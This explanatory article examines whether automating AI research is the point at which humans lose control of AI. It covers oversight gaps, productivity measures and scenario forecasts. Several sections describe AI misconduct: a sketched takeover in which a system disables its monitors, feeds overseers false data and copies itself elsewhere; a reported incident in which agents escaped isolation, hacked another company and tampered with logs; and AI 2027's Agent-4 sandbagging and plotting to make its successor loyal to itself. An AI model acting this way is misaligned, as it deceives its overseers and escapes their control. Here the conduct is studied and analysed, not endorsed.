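# Automation of AI research as the capability threshold for loss of control

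## What automating AI research means

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do the science and engineering that make AI systems more capable. It ranges from single tasks, such as fixing a bug in a training program, to the whole process. Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies already make heavy use of their existing models to build new ones. Since about 2023, many researchers, forecasters and company leaders have come to see sufficiently advanced automation of this kind as the critical point for losing control of AI. Others see it as ordinary tool use on a larger scale, or expect the same systems to help people keep control.

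As early as 1965, the mathematician Irving John Good reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual activity "could design even better machines", since designing machines is one of those activities. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

Recursive self-improvement is today's name for the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building the next ones. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) doubts that the loop is close and asks what the "self" in the phrase is. No model today rebuilds itself. People and machines at a company build the next model together, so any claim about automation depends on which steps the machines do and how much those steps matter.

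### Control, capability and disposition

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. It can happen passively, when people hand over one decision after another because the systems decide faster or better, until they can no longer take those decisions back. It can also happen actively, when the systems pursue goals of their own and work against the measures meant to contain them, for example by evading monitoring. Inside an AI company, researchers might approve training runs they no longer understand, or a model might secretly add something to the training code it writes for its successor.

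The active form requires a model to have a dangerous disposition, meaning a tendency, such as deceiving its overseers or seeking power, that would cause harm if the model had the means. An aligned system, by contrast, reliably pursues what its developers and users intend. Researchers mostly test alignment by observing behaviour, because nobody can yet say with confidence what goals, if any, current models have.

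A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator judges that a risk changes and calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's safety policy contains one for AI-driven research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. A perfectly well-behaved model can cross such a threshold. People who put the danger point at automated AI research are making a claim about ability and speed, which doesn't require knowing whether any particular model has a dangerous disposition.

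### The steps of the work

There is no settled way to break AI research into parts, and little data to base one on. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts with the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas should get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, look for bugs and assemble datasets. The two jobs overlap a good deal.

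To see how the steps fit together, suppose a team suspects that a language model learns mathematics better if its training problems go from easy to hard.

*Choosing the question* means deciding that this hunch deserves a month of work ahead of fifty others. It takes thought and some taste, but almost no computing power. *Designing the experiment* means deciding which models to compare, how many repeats to run, and how small the test models can be while still being informative about large ones. This is also mostly thought, but the computing budget already limits the choices. The next step is *writing the code* that sorts the problems and feeds them to the model. Toner and colleagues found that AI systems helped most with engineering tasks, especially coding.

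*Running the training* takes hours for a small test and weeks or months for a large run. The chips do the computation, but people or AI systems still have to monitor it. The research organisation Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks has a "running" category, which includes catching problems in live training runs and keeping large clusters of chips working.

*Reading the results* means working out whether a one-point gain on a mathematics test is real or a fluke. This takes thought, but also computing power, because laboratories routinely have a language model grade another model's answers. Finally, the team must *decide what to build next*. The decision may take an afternoon, but acting on it can use a large part of the company's chips, because the only full test of a training method is to train a big model with it.

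When AI takes over the thinking steps, those steps also use computing power, because the AI systems doing the research run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Faster thinking shortens tasks such as programming, but a two-week training run on a given set of chips still takes two weeks. Faster-thinking designers might still save time by designing the run better or seeing earlier that it isn't worth finishing.

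### Four different measures

"AI does most of our research" could mean at least four things: the share of tasks AI does, the uplift to individual researchers, the acceleration of the whole laboratory, or full automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader distinction, proposing metrics that separate the extent of automation from its effects on progress and oversight.

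**Share of tasks.** This depends heavily on what counts as a task and what counts as doing it. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from the database in which the United States describes occupations task by task. The closest entry there to an AI researcher has tasks as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computers. Epoch AI's own list has over sixty tasks in six categories, and its staff rated each from 0 to 5 by their own judgement:

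| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | Adds nothing |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
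| 5, autonomous | Does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic applied the scale to itself and reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) are somewhat uneasy about this figure. They point out that the definition of "leads" does not require the supervising person to understand the work, so a manager can approve an output without following it. Even level 4, which sounds as though it keeps people in charge, therefore indicates little about the quality of human oversight.

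**Uplift** is how much more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. It can be modest even when AI does a large share of the tasks. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI tools write 90% of their code would become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt uses thought experiments to separate several meanings of uplift. One is "serial labor acceleration", which is the X at which a company would agree to give up AI if all its staff worked X times faster. Another measure uses X times as many staff of the same quality instead of faster staff, which is worth much less to the company for the same X. A third is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This number may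 be large, but some of that work was only worth doing because AI made it quick. An employee who reports "four times" in a survey could mean any of these.

**The acceleration factor.** This is the pace of AI progress divided by its pace in some stated earlier period, and it belongs to the laboratory as a whole. It is usually smaller than the uplift, since faster staff share the same chips. Greenblatt offers a rough conversion in which research output is proportional to

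(labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

If staff work four times as fast and the chips stay the same, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. But Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and the other third to larger training runs, which faster staff don't enlarge. Overall AI progress therefore speeds up by a factor of 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75. He is unsure of the exponents, and finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 both somewhat plausible. Those would give overall factors of about 1.3 and 2.1.

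The gap shows up in real figures too. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026. Staff who used the company's best internal model put themselves at about 12 times their unaided productivity, while benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

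Toner and colleagues use **full automation** to mean that AI systems drive the entire research process. No step requires a person, though a company might still choose to keep people involved. Unlike the acceleration factor, the term doesn't specify how fast research moves. A laboratory that still depends on human staff could move much faster than a fully automated one with few chips. Epoch AI notes that, under some definitions, an intelligence explosion could begin well before the last task is automated.

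### Why the remaining steps dominate

A short formula connects the share of work that AI does to the speed of the whole. Computer scientists know it as Amdahl's law, and first used it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Let f be the share of the work that AI speeds up, counted by the time that work used to take, and let s be how many times faster it now goes. Then

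speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, with f = 0.8 and s = 10. The 80 days of work that AI takes over shrink to 8, and the other 20 days stay the same. The project now takes 28 days, which makes it about 3.6 times faster rather than 10, and 20 of those days are spent on work that AI doesn't do. If f rises to 0.95, the project takes 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 days, which is about 6.9 times faster than the original.

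However fast the AI is, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f). With f at 0.8, that limit is 5, which only an infinitely fast AI would reach. Going from an AI that works ten times faster to one that works a hundred times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8, because those 20 days remain.

| Share of the work sped up (f) | s = 10 | s = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
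| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | none |

The right-hand side of the table helps explain why people argue about the last few percent. Going from 99% to 100% automation hardly matters when s is 10, but doubles the speed when s is 100. The better the AI gets, the more the remaining slow steps limit the overall speed, and the more a company gains by removing them, including steps that exist so that a person can check something.

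METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven of METR's technical staff saved time by a factor of between 1.5 and 13 on tasks where they used a coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without one. An s of ten is near the top of that range, and these estimates do not measure f.

The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, when code takes less effort to write, they write more of it, such as extra checks or tools that save thinking later. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, considers the effect using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose coding used to fill half of a researcher's time. If code and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, the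 overall speedup could not exceed 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and there would be no reason to write more than twice as much code. Staff merged eight times as much, so either the proportions are flexible or much of the new code is unnecessary.

In Kwa's preferred model, extra code can partly make up for scarce thinking time. The model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, compared with about 1.8 from the fixed-mix formula with s = 8. After also accounting for the padding, he estimates about 2.5. Amdahl's law therefore somewhat underestimates the uplift for people who can rearrange their work.

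Toner and colleagues, however, describe an "expanding pie", in which each round of automation leads to new kinds of work that only people can do. In that case, f can stall even while AI takes over every task on the original list.

The slow part of the process, 1 − f, includes waiting for training runs to finish as well as human work such as meetings. A laboratory could therefore remove every person from the process and still have f well below 1, because its experiments take time to run on the chips it has.

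## The argument that faster AI research leaves too little time for oversight

The more a laboratory gains by removing slow steps, the more reason it has to shorten human checks, hand them to AI or drop them. A common argument for treating automated AI research as the danger point starts from there. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. Checking, correcting and governing AI systems takes calendar time, and that time doesn't shrink as fast as the research speeds up.
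3. As AI takes over the work, people leave the research process and understand less of it.
4. Ordinary errors then pile up faster than people find and fix them.
5. Eventually the laboratory builds a system that nobody can correct.

The first four premises don't require a malicious or deceptive model. Suppose a bug in the program that scores a model's answers during training gives slightly higher scores to answers that sound confident. The model learns to overstate its certainty, and so does the next model, which trains partly on the first one's output. At the old pace of research, someone who reads transcripts every week might notice the problem before the second model exists. If research moves much faster, or nobody reads the transcripts, the laboratory may build several more models before anyone notices.

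The fifth premise has a milder and a more severe version. In the milder one, nobody can correct the system because nobody understands it well enough any more, or because too much of the company's work depends on it. In the severe one, the system has a dangerous disposition to resist correction. That disposition could be one of the errors described in premise 4, because a company might train it in by accident and miss it for the same reasons that it misses other faults. So the argument assumes that one of many undetected faults could eventually be a disposition to resist correction, but not that today's models are hiding anything.

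### Four months to fix a fault

Suppose, hypothetically, that a laboratory needs four months to find, diagnose and fix a serious fault. If research moves at twice its old pace, the laboratory makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in eight months, and at ten times the old pace, as much as it used to make in forty. The finished fix may then be of little use, because the staff designed it for a model that the laboratory has since replaced.

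This can happen even if the pace doesn't keep rising. If AI research doubles in speed and then holds steady, it still makes twice as much progress before each fix. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly argues that the risk of losing control doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion and could begin to materialise now.

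How much progress the laboratory makes before the fix is ready depends a lot on whether the repair work speeds up too. The second and third columns below give that progress, measured in months at the former pace. The last column gives how quickly staff would have to finish the fix to keep it at four months of progress.

| Pace of research | Fix always takes four months | Half the work on the fix speeds up | Fix time needed |
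|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 4 | 4 | 4 months |
| Twice the old pace | 8 | 6 | 2 months |
| Ten times the old pace | 40 | 22 | 12 days |

In the third column, half of the repair work, such as writing code and running tests, speeds up as much as the research does. The other half, such as waiting for users to run into the problem and agreeing on its cause, still takes two months. At ten times the pace, the whole fix takes 2.2 months instead of four, but in that time the laboratory makes as much progress as it used to make in 22 months. If all of the repair work sped up tenfold, the laboratory would make only four months' worth of progress at the old pace during the fix, the same as before the speedup.

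The same kind of calculation shows how faults accumulate. Suppose the amount of progress that used to take a month introduces one serious fault, and staff can fix one fault a month. At the old pace, they keep up. At twice that pace, they have a backlog of 12 faults after a year, and at ten times the pace they have 108. This assumes that automated researchers introduce as many faults per unit of progress as people did. If they introduced a tenth as many, staff would keep up even at ten times the old pace.

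The doubled pace is close to METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Nobody has measured a pace near tenfold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that progress could reach that pace about a year and a half after full automation. Progress that now takes a year would then take about five weeks. The estimate assumes that a given amount of research effort keeps producing as much progress as it has in the past, and that no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power, slows the research.

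### How much oversight the work needs, and how much it gets

Extra time for oversight is of little use to people who can't understand what they are checking. In their March 2026 paper on measuring the automation of AI research, Chan and colleagues therefore define oversight as both understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors.

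They call the amount of oversight the process needs "oversight demand". "Oversight capacity" is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. A company can have the capacity and not use it, because checking costs money or because nobody bothers. They therefore define the "oversight gap" as demand minus the oversight people achieve, which may be well below capacity.

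Automation can increase the demand for oversight. Automated researchers work faster than people, so they produce more code, experiments and decisions to review each week. They may also make more errors. And if progress is faster, the decision to train the next model may lead to a bigger jump in ability than it does today, so a mistake in that decision matters more.

Automation can also reduce the capacity for oversight. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to check the work, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that comes from working on it. The research could also become harder to follow, for example because it relies on new mathematics. Even people who could follow it may get careless when they have to decide quickly.

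But Chan and colleagues also list effects that would narrow the gap. Automation can free researchers from routine work and give them more time for checking. AI agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. AI systems may also come to make fewer errors than people, or help with the checking. Chan and colleagues add that researchers might instead spend their freed time making models more capable, which would raise the demand for oversight again.

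Premises 2 to 4 amount to a prediction that the gap will widen. The March paper doesn't settle whether it will, because the data are missing. It recommends looking at several of its proposed measurements together. For example, it would be a bad sign if a company used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work were rising.

Chan and colleagues point out that governments already take years to work out what a new technology does and how to respond. Faster AI progress could leave officials even less prepared or push them into making hasty rules, though it could also get their attention sooner.

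### Following thousands of agents through summaries

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) imagines 10,000 AI agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). Together they would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week can read about 100 million words a day, averaged over the week. The agents would therefore write about ten thousand times as much as the people could read.

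Human overseers would have to rely on summaries written by other AI systems. At ten thousand to one, a 300-word page would summarize three million words of work. It would leave out nearly everything, and the reader couldn't tell whether it had left out the important part. Lermen also expects the ratio to get worse. If the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing power, which has been doubling every seven months, the ratio would reach about a million to one after four years.

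Lermen's starting figure of 1,000 tokens a second looks high. It comes from a chipmaker's test of its hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues report a much lower figure in their supplementary material. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. If each of the 10,000 agents did three such runs a day, they would still write about 150 times as much as the thousand people could read, though far less than ten thousand times as much.

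It also isn't obvious that anyone needs to read everything the agents write. Much of it is routine, and the head of a large human laboratory doesn't read every line of code either. Oversight depends on whether the summaries and spot checks pick up the serious problems. The real difficulty Lermen raises is therefore that AI systems would do the summarising. Lermen argues that alignment research has yet to produce a trustworthy automated overseer, so a laboratory can't plan its oversight on the assumption that it will have one.

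Lermen also has doubts about the human readers, because people tend to stop double-checking an automated process that usually works. False alarms make this worse. His talk on the paper, *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, describes an overseer whose last five alerts were all false. When a sixth comes, the overseer is likely to press "OK" and let the system carry on.

Anthropic and OpenAI already rely on monitoring systems to select the small share of AI activity that gets reviewed. Anthropic's systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so people read at most about one transcript in a million. OpenAI's published figures imply that its monitors escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding agents' runs for review.

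These figures measure how much oversight companies do, which may be much less than they could do. Anthropic could surely pay people to read more than 50 transcripts a week. Reading only the transcripts that monitors select may also be a sensible use of people's time, if the monitors select the right ones. The figures are good evidence that people are doing less of the review, but they don't show how many serious problems go unnoticed as a result.

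Pistillo and colleagues divide the handover of AI research to AI systems into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They find it has gone furthest in doing the work and least far in making decisions. People still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to start a major training run or release a model. But the incentive to hand over more is strong. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person to respond.

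### Outrunning society as well as the laboratory

People outside AI companies also make this argument in the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom reports that they took part in a personal capacity (*Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη*, 2026).

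The authors' main concern is an intelligence explosion, which they define as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. One danger they describe is that capabilities could grow faster than society can steer or adapt to them. Defences in computer security could keep up, because attack and defence both happen mostly on computers. Defence is harder in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time.

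They also expect automation to weaken oversight inside the laboratory. As people do less of the research, they could lose the chance to spot problems and the expertise to fix them. They write that no one yet knows how to use AI systems to oversee other AI systems reliably, and that recent models have become harder to oversee. Misaligned systems could then tamper with the training of their successors or get around containment measures.

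Their example is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had about 1,200 AI agents working on tests of their hacking ability, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. InfoCom reports that so much had happened that outside investigators had to use AI to analyse it.

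The incident is good evidence that agents can get past containment and that people struggle to follow large numbers of them. It is weaker evidence that faster AI research leaves too little time for oversight, because the agents were taking a test, not doing AI research, and the same thing could have happened at a laboratory whose research had not sped up.

The authors also worry about the balance of power. Companies, states and branches of government can check one another only while none can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre the rest. A state that went through an intelligence explosion first might turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might threaten or attack it beforehand to prevent that.

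The paper calls the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed, and says the productivity gains from automation aren't yet large enough to set one off. It adds that AI might far surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it did so in general, which would give society more time. Even AI that surpassed people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time. AI could also accelerate safety research and help people adapt. The paper still recommends that governments prepare now, because the harm could be severe and preparations take years.

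### What 25 researchers said

Worries about time also came up often in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The study interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the remaining five interviewees worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

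The interviewers asked whether AI systems that do AI research would create risks or amplify other risks, and how worried the participants were about this compared with other AI risks. According to the paper's abstract, 20 of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Field (2026) later wrote in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that the 20 "ranked" it that way, but the list of questions doesn't include a ranking exercise. The count depends on how the researchers interpreted the answers. The paper's text reports only that "many" participants held the separate view that automated AI research is the main driver of AI risk.

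Field found two concerns in most of the transcripts. In 18 of them, participants described automated AI research as something that makes all the other risks worse. In 17, they raised what Field calls "adaptation lag", the fear that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. They described regulation, institutions and human comprehension all falling behind. (By coincidence, 17 participants also expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves.)

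In sixteen transcripts, interviewees doubted that growth would be explosive, mostly on technical grounds. Since there were only 25 interviews, at least eight of these people must also have raised adaptation lag. They evidently thought people could fall behind AI progress even without explosive growth.

The interviews are useful for showing why people worry, but the sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations or contacts from a training programme in AI safety, which probably made the sample more worried. The team also approached critics of the intelligence explosion, which would have had the opposite effect. Field alone sorted the transcripts into themes, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have arrived at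 17.

### From too little time to no way back

The last step in the argument is the weakest. Less time makes errors more likely to survive, but it doesn't make them permanent. Companies can keep old versions of their models. If they find a serious fault in the newest one, they can return to an earlier version, train a new one or stop for a while. Lermen calls an alignment failure "unrecoverable" when none of these options is left, because a capable misaligned system resists correction and prevents its own replacement.

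Speed doesn't remove any of them. In the example above, a laboratory working at ten times the old pace that goes back to the version before the fault might lose progress that would once have taken forty months. But that progress took only four months, and the laboratory could repeat it in about the same time if it still had equally good automated researchers. So something besides speed has to go wrong.

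Even if its AI models have no goals of their own, a company might be able to switch its systems off but have a hard time rebuilding them. One possible reason is that nobody knows which earlier version is sound. If a faulty model helped write the training data and tests for several others, they may all have the same fault. Another possible reason is that the people who could do the work without AI have left or are out of practice.

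A model that acts against its developer could do more lasting damage. In a scenario Lermen sketches, the system first disables the tools that monitor it and feeds its overseers false data. It then gets money, for example by mining cryptocurrency, and rents computers elsewhere to run copies of itself, so that closing one data centre no longer stops it. Next it breaks into rival laboratories. Finally it secures its own power supply, uses robots to maintain its data centres and releases a virus that makes a coordinated shutdown less likely.

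Lermen points out that AI systems have already done the things in the first two stages separately. In a controlled test, for instance, an openly available model copied itself to a new server and started itself there. Doing these things together, against a developer who is trying to prevent it, would be much harder. The later stages require abilities that current models don't have, including taking over whole data centres without setting off an alarm. The sketch gives "unrecoverable" a concrete meaning, but it assumes a very capable and hostile system. Faster research could bring such a system sooner and leave people less ready for it, but the speed won't persuade someone who doubts that the system would be hostile.

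At present, a developer can simply stop training. InfoCom reports that OpenAI suspended some of its training in August 2026 after the Hugging Face incident, and suspended training of its most advanced models after finding further cases of bad behaviour by its agents. But it did so after somebody had found a problem, and premises 3 and 4 are about problems that nobody has found, which give a company no reason to stop.

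Competition is the other obstacle. In his talk, Lermen says that Anthropic cares about safety to some extent but couldn't "burn six months and still be in the lead". Automation makes a pause set a company further back. If two laboratories are both working at ten times the old pace and one stops for four months, it falls behind by what used to be forty months of progress. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the companies expect that an early lead could become a lasting one once models help to build their successors. A company might therefore refuse to stop even though it could. A rule that made all of them stop together would remove much of the reason to refuse, but somebody would still have to notice the fault in time to use the rule.

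## Scenario forecasts built around automated AI research

Some forecasters have developed the argument about lost time into scenarios with dates and numbers. Examples are Leopold Aschenbrenner's *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), and *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. In both, AI improves along existing trends until it can do AI research. Years of progress then take months, and people have to trust systems they can no longer check.

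A story like this can illustrate how the steps of the argument might follow one another without establishing that they will. The steps can also fail to follow in a coherent story. In "Plateau", a scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, a "data wall" limits progress and AI agents learn to fool the software that checks their work instead of mastering their tasks.

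### A decade of progress in a year

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and he launched his essay alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can), according to The New Atlantis's *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He therefore has a financial interest in the subject, though anyone can check his reasoning.

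Aschenbrenner starts from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that achieve the same ability with less computing power. He estimates that it advances by half an order of magnitude a year, which makes a given set of chips about three times as effective every year. Over ten years, that adds up to five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. He thinks automated researchers could probably make the same progress in a year or less. He compares the result to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2023, except that this jump would start from systems that already match expert AI researchers.

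The number of automated researchers comes from a rough calculation. He expects AI companies to have the equivalent of tens of millions of A100s, a chip from 2020, by 2027. At the prices of the time, these could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that matches the output of nearly 200 million people. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves the equivalent of about 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred people at a leading laboratory. The calculation measures the amount of text produced, not its quality, so it only works if the AI systems are as capable as the people they replace.

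Aschenbrenner's automated researchers would have no more chips for experiments than people would, and he calls this probably the most important bottleneck. He therefore doesn't claim that a million times the labour would make research a million times faster. His forecast only requires them to use the chips ten times as well, which they might do by catching bugs before a run starts, testing ideas on small models, or predicting results well enough to skip the experiment. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Much of the forecast depends on this informal testimony.

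The best objection Aschenbrenner has heard comes from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories. Bradbury attributes this to a lack of chips, in which case adding millions of automated researchers wouldn't help much either. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems and don't know what the laboratories know. Both explanations could be partly right. Academics lack both chips and inside knowledge, so their small contribution doesn't show how much each matters.

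In his timetable, AI that can do much of an engineer's job speeds up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. A year later, systems that automate over 90% of research raise the speedup to at least three times, and the tenfold pace arrives in 2028 or 2029. Automated AI research comes first because it needs no robots or biology laboratories. He points out that the explosion might therefore come before AI is much use for making biological weapons, so the world might not get a frightening but survivable warning from AI-assisted biological weapons.

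The chapter only briefly discusses loss of control, which might happen because the transition forces people to trust AI systems when they have "extremely scarce time to make the right decisions". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the related argument that society's institutions don't speed up along with technology.

### The systems in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes how humans lose control of AI at much greater length. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

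AI 2027 assigns each AI system a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments.

| Date in the story | System | Multiplier | What OpenBrain's people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Manage it closely and give it small, clear tasks |
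| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Each researcher manages a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Manage the AI coders and choose research directions |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Mostly try to keep up; only the best still add much |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's latest | 25 | |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Can barely follow the work |

The multipliers are much smaller than the increase in labour behind them. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much work as 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast, because research involves more than coding and experiments still need chips. Even in June, when the multiplier is 10, research would slow by half without people.

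As in Greenblatt's conversion, overall AI progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute only about half of AI progress to algorithms, so a multiplier of 10 on algorithmic progress makes overall progress about five times as fast.

### Where the overseers lose track

OpenBrain's staff gradually lose the ability to check their AIs' work. By April 2027, they need several days to double-check one day of Agent-3's work, and they use Agent-2 to keep the load manageable. In June, researchers wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress. By September, Agent-3 does most of the checking of Agent-4, though it can't understand Agent-4's internal reasoning.

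A technical change in March makes this much worse. Until then, OpenBrain's models reason in written English, which people and other models can read. Agent-3 reasons in long lists of numbers that it passes back to itself, which the scenario calls "neuralese", so staff have to ask it what it was thinking or try to work it out with crude tools. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the first automated researchers still think in mostly faithful English, problems will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". The outcome therefore depends heavily on a design choice that is unrelated to the speed of research.

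Loss of control in the scenario also depends on the AI having a dangerous disposition. Unlike Agent-3, which only tells people what they want to hear, Agent-4 plots against them. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research and gain influence, and it plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. Faster research helps Agent-4 hide this disposition, but the disposition comes from what the training rewards.

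OpenBrain gets a warning. Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks after random noise disrupts its workings, as if it had been trying to do them badly. Tools that look for signs of deception inside Agent-4 also raise alarms, but they are known for false positives, and the evidence as a whole is inconclusive.

The company can still stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, as its safety team wants. However, DeepCent is only two months behind. With algorithmic progress running at 50 times the ordinary pace, OpenBrain would lose about eight years' worth of ordinary progress by pausing for two months. After somebody leaks the safety team's memo in October, a joint committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to go back to Agent-3.

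AI 2027 has two endings, which diverge over whether to keep using Agent-4. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, with some quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which wins officials' trust by being extremely useful and good at office politics. In this ending, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their future. In the other ending, the committee decides to slow down, and people stay in control. Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer the decision to slow down, though they don't endorse everything that follows from it.

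Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, accepts this in exchange for giving people something specific to examine. The scenario's notes give 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI at the time of writing, though the authors' medians were somewhat later. The authors also consider it plausible that the developments of 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower.

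### What other forecasters expected

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 18 people how likely a big acceleration was. Eight were experts, chosen for their experience in AI research or AI forecasting. The other ten were "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well at predicting world events.

The main question was whether "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with gains from better algorithms. The scenario in *AI 2027* would easily meet this condition. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

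METR then asked them to suppose that AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. However, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then. The experts apparently saw a big difference between doing a month's project well and doing the whole job, which fits the earlier point about the last few percent of the work.

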